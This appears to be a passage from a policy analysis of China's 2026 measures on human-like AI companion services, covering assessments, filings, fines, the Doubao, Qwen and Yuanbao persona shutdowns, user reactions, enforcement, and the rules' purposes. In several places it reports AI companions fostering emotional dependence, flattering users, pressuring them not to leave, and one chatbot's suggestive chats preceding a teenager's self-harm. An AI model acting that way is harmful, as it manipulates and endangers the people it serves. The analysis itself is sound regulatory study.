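Dependence isn't on the list, although preventing it is one of the main aims of the measures. Just Security notes that it comes up only indirectly, through data on time spent and the general review of safeguards. The CAC's draft covered it better because it required the assessment to cover compliance with Articles 8 to 20, which included the duties to assess users' dependence and warn them about it. The final text dropped that item from the assessment.

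A careful provider would still cover dependence under "security safeguards", since Article 10 requires it to be able to warn users about the risk. But a provider that wanted to avoid the subject could report average daily use. Suppose 98,000 people use an app for 20 minutes a day and 2,000 use it for five hours. The average is about 26 minutes, which looks harmless. The provincial office would learn much more from the share of users who spend over two hours a day on the app and what the provider did about them.

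Zhang Li proposed in 法治日报 that companies specifically assess, and limit, any interaction design that may cause dependence or heavy spending. A company would then have to examine a feature such as a character's "secret space" before releasing it, without having to diagnose users.

### A start-up's first 14 months

Suppose a company with 12 employees in Hangzhou builds a text-based companion for adults, using a language model that another Chinese company has already filed with the CAC. It adds voice conversations in month 6 and reaches 100,000 monthly users in month 14. The table assumes that officials think the app can influence public opinion, so the older filing rules also apply.

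| Stage | What the company prepares | Who receives or checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | First security assessment | Zhejiang's CAC office |
| Launch | Algorithm filing | The CAC, through its online filing system |
| Launch | Registration under the generative AI rules | Zhejiang's CAC office |
| Launch | Ethics review | The company's ethics committee, and outside experts if the system counts as high-risk |
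| Launch | Proof of assessment and filing; details of AI labels | App stores |
| Month 6, voice added | Second security assessment | Zhejiang's CAC office |
| Month 6, voice added | Changes to the algorithm filing and, if needed, the registration | The same offices as at launch |
| Month 14, 100,000 monthly users | Third security assessment | Zhejiang's CAC office |

The second and third reports can reuse much of the first, so they will probably take less work. But three assessments in 14 months is a lot for 12 people. If the app offered anything resembling health care, the company would also have to follow the health authorities' rules under Article 31. Bai Runxuan, an analyst at CCID Consulting, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that compliance costs would rise, and accepted that the measures might cause a short-term industry shake-out.

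Under the ethics rules, 解, 任 and 周 explain, a company doesn't have to repeat the expert review if it has already completed a filing that included an ethics review. It is unclear whether a chat app needs expert review at all, because the category closest to companion AI is "human-machine fusion systems" that strongly affect people's emotions or health.

Adding voice clearly counts as a new function for human-like interaction, but it is less clear whether adding a character does. A platform whose users create 500 characters a day could hardly file a report for each one, yet a jealous boyfriend character may change the risk more than adding voice does. A sensible provider would assess its character-creation tools once, then reassess when it allows a new type of relationship.

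### Algorithm filing and the app-store check

The algorithm filing is a separate procedure from the security assessment. Under the 2022 rules, a company gives the CAC its name, the type of algorithm, how it uses the algorithm, a self-assessment and the information it will make public. It must update the filing when these details change and cancel it when the service closes. Article 26 of the final measures requires CAC offices to verify the filings every year.

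The 2022 rules require filing only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Article 26 requires providers to file "in accordance with" those rules, which could mean that every provider must file or only those the 2022 rules already covered. Latham & Watkins takes the narrower view and advises companies that already have to file to consider updating their filings. A small provider could reasonably argue that it doesn't have to file, because private conversations with a virtual girlfriend seem unlikely to mobilise anyone. But relying on this argument would be risky, since an app store may refuse an app that has no filing.

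The 2022 rules give a company ten working days after its service starts to submit the algorithm filing, but an app store carrying out the Article 25 check may want to see the filing before it lists the app. For most mobile apps, the practical deadline is therefore before launch.

The check gives the CAC a way to reach small developers it may not know about. But it works only if the store recognises that an app is covered, and a developer can describe a companion as a writing tool. Article 25 also requires the store to verify the assessment, but the store does not have to judge whether the contents are accurate. Services that run on ordinary websites and toys that work without an app avoid the check because they do not go through the stores.

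### How far is supervision tiered?

The measures don't define any tiers of supervision, although Article 3 provides for supervision by category and level. MLex's *China issues rules for companionship AI with tiered oversight* describes this provision as "tiered supervision", and Just Security calls the framework careful and tiered on paper. The provider of an app with 200 users has to assess the same listed subjects at launch as the provider of an app with 200 million, and reaching a user threshold leads to another assessment of the same kind.

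Other provisions allow some variation. Content staff and technology must suit the type and size of the service, minors get stronger protection, and officials can choose which companies to inspect. This is better described as flexibility than as a system of tiers, because the rules don't assign companies to levels with specific duties.

Size is also a poor measure of risk for companion AI. An app with 5,000 users who each talk to a virtual partner for four hours a day may do more harm than one with 500,000 users who occasionally ask a cartoon character for sleep advice. Ma Yufei proposes basing risk levels on how strong the service's persona is, how strongly it caters to users' emotions, how much its design encourages them to keep coming back and how continuous the interaction is. Services at higher levels would have stricter duties on labelling, time limits, protecting minors and letting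 users exit.

Ma's proposal fits the problem much better than user numbers do, although someone would still have to measure those features. The CAC could combine it with the pre-launch testing that 董 and 汪 want by having every provider complete a short risk questionnaire and requiring the full assessment only from large or high-scoring services. The cartoon cat's developer would then file only a few pages, and provincial officials would have more time to spend on virtual-partner services.

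### The sandbox and the summons

A sandbox is a controlled setting where a company can test a product before or during release. Article 28 has the CAC promote the creation of AI sandbox platforms and encourages providers to use them for development and safety testing. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute also encouraged their use when the measures took effect, according to Xinhua.

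Participation in the sandbox is voluntary, and the measures give providers little reason to join. A provider that uses the sandbox still has to complete the security assessment, and Article 28 doesn't protect it from penalties for problems found in testing. A company with a troubling feature might therefore prefer to test it privately. The CAC could make the sandbox more attractive by accepting its test results as part of the assessment and promising not to penalize companies for faults they fix before release.

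Under Article 29, officials can summon a company's legal representative or head for a formal talk when its service has fairly serious security risks or has had an incident. The company must then correct the problem. The talk makes a senior person answer for the product, and news of it could worry investors. The draft reserved this power for authorities at provincial level or above. The final text requires only that officials act within their prescribed powers and procedures, so lower-level offices may be able to use the power too.

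### Fines or a stop order?

The draft provided for warnings, public criticism, correction orders and, in serious cases, suspension. The final measures add fines. In 2023, by contrast, the CAC removed fines and the power to terminate services from the final version of the generative AI rules, according to PwC's August 2023 briefing.

Where no law or administrative regulation sets a penalty, Article 30 works in stages:

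| Situation | Sanction |
|---|---|
| A violation | Warning, public criticism or correction order; officials may also suspend new registrations or other related services |
| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | Order to stop the service; optional fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about 1,500 to 15,000 dollars) |
| Threat to life or health, with harmful consequences | Fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about 15,000 to 30,000 dollars) |

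The fines are low because a 2021 State Council notice limits fines created by departmental rules to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if a violation affects life, health or financial security and has harmful consequences. The CAC therefore set the highest fines it could without special approval from the State Council.

The fines won't deter a large company, and even a small one could afford them. An app with 100,000 monthly users, 5 percent of whom pay 30 yuan a month, would earn 150,000 yuan a month, so the maximum ordinary fine would equal about 20 days' revenue.

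The power to stop a service is a much stronger deterrent than the ordinary fine. In Geopolitechs's translation, officials may impose that fine only in addition to a stop order, so it adds little to a company's reasons to comply, because any company that is fined has already had its service stopped. This reading also leaves officials without a stand-alone fine for violations that deserve more than a warning but less than a stop order.

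Officials may hesitate to close a popular app, because thousands of attached users would lose their companions overnight. Suspending new registrations is more practical because it lets existing users keep their companions but still hurts the business. An app that loses 10 percent of its users each month and can't replace them would fall from 100,000 users to about 73,000 in three months. Officials can also use this sanction at the first stage, before a company has refused to comply.

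The stop order may be open to legal challenge because China's Administrative Penalty Law lets departmental rules create warnings, public criticism and limited fines, but not business closures. If a provider challenged an order on that ground, officials could reply that they were correcting a violation rather than imposing a penalty. Few companies would want to dispute this with the regulator that handles their filings.

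Fines under other laws can be far larger. The Personal Information Protection Law allows up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover for serious violations. A provider could be fined 250 times as much for seriously mishandling chat records as the measures allow for failing to contact a suicidal user's family. In 法治日报, Zhang Li called for raising the cost of personal data violations, but the case for doing so seems stronger for the duties that protect users' lives.

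### The missing technical standard

Chinese AI rules often state a general duty and leave a technical standard to define, sometimes precisely, how companies meet it. For example, TC260's February 2024 document on illegal content, which accompanied the generative AI measures, required providers to test their models with at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of them. TC260 later developed the document into a national standard, according to the translator's note to CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*.

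A standard for companion AI could work the same way. For example, it could require a provider to send its characters 1,000 goodbye messages and set a maximum share of replies that pressure the user to stay. It could also specify when continuous use ends, which signs of dependence require a warning, and what an assessment must report about those signs.

TC260 doesn't appear to have published any standard yet, even in draft, from the call for submissions that Singer and Sheehan reported in February 2026. In late November, Ma Yufei wrote that labelling was the only subject relevant to these services that had a mandatory national standard, and that no standard combined the separate requirements on emotion recognition, labels, data security and algorithms. Hong Yanqing's test for emotional interaction is still a proposal.

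In April TC260 consulted on other, more general AI guidance, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). In July its AI safety group discussed a mandatory standard for AI agents and guidance for six sectors, including education and health care. A short Sina report on the meeting doesn't mention companion AI, but this is only weak evidence that the group had no work on it under way.

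The agent standard is easy to misunderstand because its Chinese title uses 智能体, which chatbot apps also use for custom personas. People's Posts and Telecommunications News says the standard addresses agents that act on their own, misuse tools or exceed their permissions. Most of these problems arise only when a companion can do more than talk, such as a virtual boyfriend that can order gifts with the user's money.

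Companion robots may get detailed rules sooner than companion apps. On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a consultation on a proposed mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Xinhua reports that the standard would limit excessive emotional companionship, ban encouraging emotional dependence and require a single control that turns off the robot's emotional mode. The ministry is still consulting on whether to start the project, so the standard will probably not be finished soon.

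Even a finished standard might not be binding, because most Chinese standards in this field are only recommended. Ma notes that courts usually treat them as a guide to how careful a company should have been, not as legal duties, and therefore wants mandatory standards for terms, test methods and disclosure. This concern is fair for lawsuits but less serious for filings, because provincial officials can expect a company to follow a recommended standard or explain why it didn't.

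Ma is also right to want public consultation and disclosure of who has an interest in a standard. The companies that sell AI companions have the best data on their use, and would benefit from a generous definition of "excessive". The drafters may also measure whatever is easiest. Ma lists time spent, messages per day, the share of emotional words and night-time use as possible indicators of over-catering, but none of them shows whether a companion is flattering someone. A standard that relies on them may require more reminders and night-time limits without reducing flattery.

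## How companies and regulators have applied the rules

In the two weeks up to 15 July 2026, Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew custom personas from their main apps, which are among China's leading chatbots. Officials had not yet used any of the new sanctions, and the measures didn't require the withdrawals. An adult may still have a virtual partner, and a platform may still let users design one if it meets the duties on warnings, crises, data and assessment.

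### The shutdowns

Tencent moved first, ending the feature in its Yuanbao assistant on 30 June. ByteDance announced on the evening of 3 July that Doubao would drop it too, and Alibaba's Qwen followed a day later. According to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026), Qwen planned to act in two steps, starting with the human-like and user-made personas.

| App | Announcement | End of the feature | What users could keep |
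|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | June | 30 June | Whatever they saved to their own device |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 July | 15 July | Persona details and chats, which they could view and save until 15 October |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 4 July | 10 July for human-like and user-made personas, 15 July for the rest | Nothing in the app after the shutdown |

Doubao's users therefore had 12 days to say goodbye, and a Qwen user with a home-made companion had only six.

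Just Security puts Doubao's monthly users at roughly 345 million in March 2026 and Qwen's at around 166 million. The companies don't appear to have published how many of these people used custom personas, but industry insiders told China Newsweek that the number was fairly small. Even 1 percent of Doubao's users would be about 3.5 million people.

On the afternoon of the 15 July switch-off, a reporter from The Beijing News could still use the personas that Doubao and Qwen recommended, although Doubao no longer allowed new ones and Qwen displayed a shutdown notice. By the evening, Doubao's persona tab had disappeared.

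What happened to the chats is less clear. According to the Doubao notice, after 15 October ByteDance would handle the data under its privacy policy and users could no longer view or restore it in the app. Sixth Tone describes this as permanent deletion and reports that users could move their data to Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app. The notice, as The Beijing News reports it, does not promise deletion or transfer, and mentions Maoxiang only as a place to create new personas and start conversations. Users who wanted ByteDance to erase their chats would have been wise to request deletion explicitly.

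Article 16, which gives users a right to copy their chat records, came into force on the day Qwen finished removing the feature. Users who missed the deadline could still ask Alibaba for a copy under the Personal Information Protection Law if the company had kept the records, but that is much harder than pressing a button in the app.

### What stayed

Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao all kept their general assistants. English-language reports made the change sound broader than it was, because 智能体 can mean either a custom persona or an AI agent. Even Xinhua reported in English that the three platforms had suspended their "AI agent features", which readers could take to mean that China had switched off software that books tickets or writes code.

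The measures were not aimed at agents that perform tasks. Zhang Linghan, an AI law scholar, told Southern Metropolis Daily that they had never covered tools for looking things up or writing documents. Huang Wenhong of the China Center for Information Industry Development, a government research institute, said the measures set safety limits for human-like services and did not hold back custom agents in general.

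The companies behind Doubao and Qwen removed much that the measures probably allow. According to Quartz, both services had let users create study tutors, lovers, celebrity characters and therapy-style bots that had no professional licence. A tutor that only teaches falls under the education exclusion, but the platforms removed tutors too because they closed the whole feature instead of reviewing each persona.

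### Why the platforms gave up the feature

ByteDance's own explanation was a "product function adjustment". NetEase Cloud Music likewise called the 14 July closure of its companion app Miaoshi a normal business adjustment. The dates make these explanations hard to take at face value, but they let the companies avoid conceding that the old feature might have broken the new rules.

Zhang Linghan thinks the platforms feared that a persona built as a tool might start remembering the user's feelings and gradually turn into a companion. Zhang said a company with so many personas on its platform can't easily check each one, so it closes access to them to be safe. Zhu Keli, who heads a private economic research institute, gave The Beijing News much the same explanation.

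This is plausible, but the main difficulty is that a persona's description wouldn't reveal much about how people use it. A persona described as a "history teacher" may console a lonely user every evening, and the company would find out only by monitoring the conversations. The number of personas is a smaller problem. If users had made 5 million of them and a reviewer needed two minutes to read each description, the work would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 83 people working full time for a year, which ByteDance could afford.

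Tian Feng, who runs an AI research institute, emphasises liability. Tian points out that Doubao and Qwen easily exceed the user thresholds for a security assessment, and argues that user-made personas would have exposed them to unlimited joint responsibility for content they couldn't control. Tian thinks moving that risk out of the main app was the cheapest way to comply.

The measures cap fines at 200,000 yuan, so "unlimited" is too strong, and filing an assessment is a small expense for companies of this size. The more serious risk is an order to suspend new registrations or stop a service. Officials might direct such an order at Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot, if the offending personas were there, but ByteDance would have a much smaller business at stake if they were in Maoxiang.

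ByteDance's conduct fits this version of Tian's argument best. The company closed personas in one app and, in the same notice, invited users to make new ones in another, Maoxiang. If checking personas were impossible, Maoxiang would have the same problem. The rest of the explanation comes from insiders, who told China Newsweek that personas were a side feature for the big companies, so the companies had little reason to pay for compliance or accept the risk.

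Tian also cites the Shanghai regulator's removal of 14,000 personas as evidence that platforms can't police themselves. That number means little without the total number of personas on Shanghai's platforms. If the total were 10 million, the regulator would have removed 0.14 percent of them.

One user, whom China Newsweek calls Li Ziyi, complained that the companies had removed everything without separating adults from minors or good content from bad. The criticism is fair, because the ban on virtual partners protects under-18s, and a platform could have asked only the people who wanted a persona to prove their age. Li Di, the head of the AI company Nextie, was less worried and told the magazine that a little early overcorrection could help the industry agree on proper conduct before the limits settled at a reasonable point.

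### What users lost

The Associated Press' *'I still miss him'* (2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. Li cried for days after losing him and said it was like being "forced to be separated by our parents".

Much of what people missed was the companion's memory of them. Li Ziyi once mentioned loving crayfish, and when Li asked a week later what to have for lunch, the companion suggested it. Li doubted a living person would have remembered. Cheng Lu, the user who had found acceptance in an AI companion, burst into tears when she saw the shutdown notice. She had first turned to the companion when her family life, studies and friendships were all going badly and people around her thought she was making a fuss.

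For some users the loss began earlier. Wu Han had talked to an AI companion, a "gentle older sister", since October 2024 and noticed in April that it had become colder. When Wu asked for a hug, it replied that Wu was too young for that sort of thing. Wu guessed that the platform had started preparing for the new rules. A company can effectively take away a companion by changing the model or its instructions, even if the service stays open.

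Personas of the dead were the hardest to replace. Just Security found users of the social platform Rednote mourning characters modelled on late partners and relatives. They had trained some of these characters for years to speak in the dead person's voice. The woman who had rebuilt her dead boyfriend as a persona told China Newsweek she had hoped it would help her through her grief. She felt she had lost him again when she learned of the shutdown.

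But some parents who worried about how much their small children used AI companions said they were relieved, according to Just Security. None of the reporting shows how common either reaction was, and people who have lost an AI companion are more likely to post about it than relieved parents are.

Users also protested. Associated Press reports that some uninstalled the apps and others urged people to call the companies and the authorities. Some tried to recreate their AI partners by uploading old chats to a different app. This can restore shared memories, but the new companion runs on a different model with different hidden instructions, so it may well sound like someone else.

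Many Chinese people suspected that the government wanted women to give up AI boyfriends and have babies. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, told the Associated Press that any app that kept women too absorbed to give birth got banned. There is no direct evidence for the suspicion, though it is understandable because China is trying to raise its birth rate. The measures would be an odd way to do that, since they ban virtual partners for minors but not for adult women.

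Money was a smaller grievance. The Beijing News found 344 complaints about personas on a consumer complaints platform by 15 July, though some had nothing to do with the shutdowns. One customer had bought an "AI girlfriend" membership that promised unlimited chat and then had to pay for a higher tier. Another, who claimed to be a minor, had paid to unlock a companion on an app that later restricted all its romantic characters without warning and offered no way to reach customer service. If that user was under 18, the app was right to restrict the character. The measures don't settle whether the app owed a refund.

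### The companion apps

Dedicated companion apps couldn't remove their personas without closing down, so most of them added checks and cleaned up their characters.

| App | What happened | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Maoxiang | ByteDance directed Doubao's persona users to it | Open, with new personas allowed |
| Zhumengdao | Added identity checks for adults; announced a content clean-up on 13 July | Open |
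| EchoMe | Officials had it removed from app stores in May | Still missing on 21 July |
| MoMood | Suspended itself on 21 May | Open again by 14 July |
| Miaoshi | Announced its closure in mid-June | Closed on 14 July |
| Miaowu | Added identity checks | Open, with sexualised characters still on show |

Maoxiang matters most because ByteDance directed people leaving Doubao to it. Chinese media reported that the app had its own review and anti-addiction systems. Just Security points out that the privacy policy Maoxiang updated on 15 July says only that the app "may" require age verification. The policy also leaves minor mode largely to users and their guardians. ByteDance moved the personas out of its general chatbot without clearly having solved how to identify their users.

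On 28 May, the internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district told Southern Metropolis Daily that it had made the company behind EchoMe take the app down for correction after seeing the newspaper's report on its spring tests. The company promised identity checks, but the app still hadn't returned by 21 July.

MoMood came back sooner, with much stricter sign-up requirements. People's Daily Overseas Edition found in August that both MoMood and its rival EVE required adults to enter a name, a national ID number and an emergency contact's phone number. MoMood had cut its services for minors to English practice and help with managing emotions. Collecting emergency contacts shows that some companies were preparing for the crisis duty, but it doesn't show that anyone would call those contacts.

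When Southern Metropolis Daily returned to Miaowu on 15 July, it found a new identity check, but also many characters in revealing clothes. One character was a 16-year-old girl, and one storyline involved dating one's own younger sister. An identity check may keep some children out, but it doesn't stop the app from offering adults a sexualised child character.

Other small apps published notices about "content governance" and reviewed their existing characters. China Newsweek reported that some characters could no longer reply because their old conversations contained too much sensitive material. Users could still read those conversations in full.

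Several apps reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen, according to Sixth Tone. There seems to be no reliable count of these users, or of those who moved to foreign apps. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that she doubted the rules would do much to derail companion AI, since companies were already working on alternatives.

That may be better for the industry than for users. Just Security warns that if people move to smaller platforms that put off compliance, regulators will again be waiting for harm to happen. The assessment thresholds partly address this risk. An app with 70,000 monthly users that gained 30,000 from Doubao would reach 100,000 and have to assess itself again. One that grew from 5,000 to 35,000 would not have to, even though its staff might be far less able to cope.

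Tian expects the services that survive to include licensed companion services for older people and others with particular needs, but the measures require an assessment and filings, not a licence. Tian also predicts that large companies will keep companions in separate apps, as ByteDance already does.

Some of the demand may move to hardware. On 30 June, as Yuanbao was removing its personas, the robot maker UBTech launched a line of lifelike companion robots priced from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan (about 18,000 to 146,000 dollars). The company told Southern Metropolis Daily that the robots were for adults and offered companionship, "not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner". The measures would allow it to sell robots to adults as romantic partners, so its marketing was more cautious than the rules required. On 4 July, the industry's trade bodies called on companies to guard against ethical risks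 and protect privacy. Zhang Li, the law professor interviewed by 法治日报, said advertisements shouldn't promise to cure loneliness or replace family affection.

### Enforcement before and after 15 July

Most of the large enforcement figures come from a general campaign against AI abuse that began in April, three months before the measures took effect. Shanghai's internet regulator announced on 26 June that it had removed more than 14,000 personas that broke the rules, Southern Metropolis Daily reported. The new measures weren't yet in force, so it can't have acted under them.

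In its notice of 6 July, the CAC gave a national figure for the campaign's first phase that is similar to Shanghai's: over 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and personas. The two offices probably counted differently, because if the national total included all of Shanghai's personas, the rest of China would have contributed almost nothing. The first phase also dealt with unregistered models, missing AI labels and the poisoning of training data, so the national figure doesn't measure action against companion AI.

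The CAC turned to AI characters more directly on 20 July, when it announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online. Its initial targets included AI software that creates unsuitable characters and produces suggestive or vulgar content. Officials were then to check how children enter and leave minor mode, and whether that mode contains potentially addictive features such as tipping. These checks are closer to the new duties because they test how the product works rather than only searching for banned words.

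The CAC's notice of 2 September covers the second phase of the wider AI campaign. By then officials had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, about 49,000 accounts and 5.61 million pieces of content. Most of the examples involve other abuses, such as fake disaster footage, face-swapping and violent cartoons for children. One concerns four services whose personas had obscene material in their cover pictures, descriptions or conversations. The CAC masked the services' names, so parents couldn't tell from the notice whether their child had one.

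Zhejiang's regulator also offered its main platforms individual compliance consultations, and Guangdong's told several apps separately what to correct. This helps those companies, but start-ups elsewhere can't learn from guidance given in private. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told Economic Information Daily on 15 July that officials still needed to work out more detailed supervision and coordinate better between departments. Publishing decisions with reasons would help them do both.

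No fine under the measures appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The September notice lists warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure among the steps officials take against services that refuse to correct problems. It doesn't say that any of the four services paid a fine, or specify which law officials applied.

There are innocent explanations for this. A company that fixes its app when told to will rarely reach the stage at which the measures allow a fine. Officials must also apply higher-ranking laws first, so they may well punish a pornographic persona under rules that are years older. EchoMe was removed from the app stores without use of the new measures, and that probably hurt the small company more than a fine of 100,000 yuan would have.

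The cases that officials and newspapers have described in detail involve sexual content or the protection of minors, which inspectors already knew how to look for. No reported case yet involves an adult who became dependent on an AI companion because it flattered them, a character that kept a user from leaving, or a provider that failed to call an emergency contact.

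## Whether the rules move from content safety to emotional safety

The known cases concern sexual content and minors, which doesn't fit well with a popular description of the rules as a move from "content safety" to "emotional safety". The phrase seems to come from Winston Ma, an adjunct professor at New York University's law school. He told CNBC in December 2025 that the draft "highlights a leap from content safety to emotional safety", according to Wilkins in *China Planning Crackdown on AI That Harms Mental Health of Users*.

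Some later reports credited the phrase to the Chinese authorities. Digital Watch's *New Chinese rules target AI chatbots and emotional manipulation* attributes the idea to "officials" but names none. Park (2026), in *China Bans AI Companions for Minors as First-of-Kind Regulation Takes Effect*, presents it as the regulators' term. Park's article isn't reliable on details, since it also says the measures require a human to take over when users express thoughts of self-harm, a requirement the CAC dropped in April.

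No Chinese regulator appears to have used the phrase "from content safety to emotional safety," and it isn't in any of the 32 articles. The closest wording is in Article 10, which requires providers to be able to guide users on "emotional boundaries" and protect their mental health. SiliconANGLE's *China outlines rules to regulate human-like AI companion apps* (2025) quotes the CAC's stated aims for the draft as healthy development, national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights.

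State media came closer, with Xinhua writing in July of curbing "emotional dependency". Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, described the bans on fostering dependence and manipulating users as going beyond "content restrictions". Chen's article draws much the same distinction as Ma but does not use the slogan.

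### What the claim means

The claim is that earlier Chinese AI rules governed what a model may say, while these also govern how a relationship with a model affects a person. A content filter would always pass the sentence "I missed you today." But if an AI companion sends it 20 times a day to a man who has stopped seeing his friends, it could be part of a breach.

The scope of the rules has changed in the same direction, from being defined by the content a service generates in the 2023 measures (translated in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023) to being defined by continuous emotional interaction in the new ones. Zhao (2026) likewise says in *China's new AI rules* that the earlier rules focused mainly on content safety, algorithms and data protection.

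"Leap" is still too strong a word for this shift. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms already banned algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending, and the 2023 measures told providers to prevent minors from relying too much on generative AI. Those clauses were brief, while the new measures add specific product requirements, such as a reminder after two hours of use and a working way to exit.

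"Emotional" isn't quite the right word either, because the over-catering ban would still apply to an AI companion that has led a woman to drop her friends, even if she is content with it. Two law firms chose better terms. William Fry's *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI* refers to the "relationship layer" of AI products, and *AI Companionship Without Manipulation* (Fang, Dong and Yuan, 2026) calls the final measures a "relationship-safety framework".

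### Sorting the articles

Counting the articles by subject gives a rough test of the claim. Nine of the 32 (Articles 1–7, 28 and 32) cover matters such as aims, scope and encouragement, and impose no specific duty on companies. The table sorts the other 23 by main subject. Articles 8 and 10 each cover two subjects in separate parts, so each appears twice, for a total of 25 entries.

| Subject | What belongs here | Articles | Entries |
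|---|---|---|---|
| Content | What the AI may generate | 8 (items 1–4) | 1 |
| Relationship | The user's attachment, state of mind, safety or freedom to leave | 8 (items 5–6), 10 (second paragraph), 13, 14, 15, 18, 19 | 7 |
| Data | What the provider collects, protects, shares or trains on | 11, 12, 16, 17 | 4 |
| Oversight | How the provider runs and answers for the service, and how others check it | 9, 10 (first paragraph), 20–27, 29–31 | 13 |

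Relationship entries outnumber content entries by seven to one. Counted the same way, the 2023 generative AI measures would have only one relationship entry, the clause on minors' over-reliance. The wording of Article 8 also suggests a move towards emotional safety. Its first four items ban "generating content" of various kinds, while the next two omit those words and ban conduct towards the user. Geopolitechs's English translation and シティユーワ法律事務所's Japanese translation both show this change in wording.

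However, the count understates the importance of content. The first item of Article 8 alone covers more than a dozen kinds of political, criminal and other banned material. Article 11 also applies core socialist values to training data, and Article 18 requires AI labels. If those two articles moved to the content row, the count would be six to three.

Digital Policy Alert sorts the articles differently. Its *Content moderation regulation in Interim Measures* (2026) puts Article 8, including the bans on flattery and manipulation, under content moderation. The tracker classes Article 10 as a design requirement and, in its entry on user rights, Article 16 as consumer protection.

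More than half the entries concern oversight. Geopolitechs describes the final text as part of a transition from content moderation to the governance of platforms and AI systems, which fits these numbers better than Ma's phrase does. The oversight articles do little to enforce the relationship duties, because security assessments aren't required to cover dependence. The measures are much more specific about how a companion should treat its user than about how officials should check that it does.

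### Consumer protection or addiction control?

People who agree that the rules govern relationships still disagree about what the rules are for. Just Security comes closest to treating them as a new kind of consumer protection. It describes dependence as a risk that companies can design into a product, and argues that such a product can do harm even if it never mentions self-harm and discloses that it is a machine. Several duties fit this reading well, including those on leaving a conversation, copying chat records and handling complaints. The market regulator, which enforces consumer law, is also one of the five departments that issued the rules.

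The legal basis fits it less well. Article 1 doesn't name China's consumer rights law in either version. The Chinese text of the draft named the Civil Code, which governs private rights, but the final text doesn't. The final list ends with "other laws", so these omissions aren't conclusive. More importantly, the measures themselves give a harmed user no right to compensation.

Consumer law also usually lets informed adults keep products they like, but these rules may protect them from AI companions even when they want to keep using them. Xin Yanyan told Legal Affairs Reference that the system would have to keep working out in practice how to balance users' autonomy with their protection.

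Singer and Sheehan see the draft mainly as an extension of China's campaigns against internet and gaming addiction. Caixin Global also emphasized addiction in its headline, *China Proposes Limits on AI Companion Apps to Curb Addiction* (2025). The best evidence for this view is the draft's use of familiar measures, namely time reminders, a minor mode and guardian controls.

But Singer and Sheehan also note that the draft went beyond addiction to other harms, particularly suicide. The ban on virtual partners for minors is even harder to explain as a measure against addiction. China lets children play online games for an hour on a Friday evening but doesn't let providers offer them virtual partners at all, so the objection must be to the relationship itself rather than the time spent on it.

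### Ideology and social stability

BTW Media saw the draft as evidence of Beijing's focus on "social stability and information control". Stability and information control are separate aims, and the evidence for them differs.

The argument that the rules are a form of ideological control rests mainly on their content requirements. Scientific American reported that the draft would require human-like AI to espouse "core socialist values", and the final measures kept a version of that requirement. Suppose a woman asks her AI boyfriend about the famine her grandmother survived around 1960. An honest answer could count as "historical nihilism", even in a private conversation. In a paper comparing Chinese and American rules, Xin Yanyan, who is broadly sympathetic to the Chinese approach, describes it as building values into the design of AI.

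Most of this control isn't new. The 2023 measures already applied core socialist values to public chatbots, including companions, so the CAC didn't need another regulation for that. The final measures even dropped the draft's requirement that training data reflect traditional culture.

Monitoring private conversations for signs of dependence or danger is a more serious concern. The measures don't require providers to send those conversations to the government, but companies must help the police with investigations under other Chinese laws. Monitoring meant to protect lonely people could therefore make it easier for the authorities to find out what they think.

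The best-known version of the social stability reading concerns marriage and births. Matt Sheehan told the Wall Street Journal that officials dislike the idea of chatbots taking many people out of the marriage market, according to Fox Business' *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens*. He imagined 15 million Chinese women saying they aren't having children because their partner is a chatbot.

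Fifteen million would be about a fifth of the 70.3 million active users that the research firm QuestMobile counted on China's AI social apps in November 2025, according to Caixin Global. That makes the scenario conceivable, but the count includes men and casual users, and Sheehan offered the 15 million as a hypothetical. In their February article, Sheehan and Singer discussed addiction and suicide at length but didn't mention marriage or births.

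Some of the text supports this reading. Article 10 forbids providers from aiming to replace social interaction, and Article 6 encourages companionship for older people and care for children but doesn't mention single adults. Xinhua also cited experts who feared a broader decline in social connection.

The difficulty is still that the rules allow adults to have virtual partners. A single woman of 28 who is happy with a virtual boyfriend and never looks for a husband is exactly the kind of person Sheehan thinks officials worry about. But the over-catering ban concerns harm to the user's real relationships, and she has no partner to lose. Article 10 might apply if the company set out to replace her social life. Otherwise, she gets a reminder every two hours and can keep using the service.

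The rules may not have a single purpose. Wilkins cites Sheehan's observation that Chinese AI policy ideas come mostly from scholars, analysts and industry experts, although the CAC has the final word. The police and the economic planners, who also signed the measures, presumably had different aims. Addiction control and product safety explain most of what is new in the text, and ideology explains much of what it repeats from earlier rules. The demographic motive is plausible, but it is the judgement of outside observers, and no known official statement supports it.

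### What enforcement suggests so far

Enforcement alone gives little evidence of the move to emotional safety. But its focus on sexual content and minors probably reflects what is easy to prove more than what officials care about. An inspector can see a suggestive profile picture without opening any chats, but there is no agreed threshold for dependence. The measures have also been in force for less than five months.

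Sexual content and dependence can also overlap. CTILS describes a Chinese teenager who became addicted to a chatbot and harmed herself under the influence of its suggestive conversations. Li Di of Nextie believes some companies use sexual chat to keep people paying. If so, removing it may also reduce dependence, but it would not stop a chatbot from fostering dependence in non-sexual ways, such as making users feel guilty for going out.

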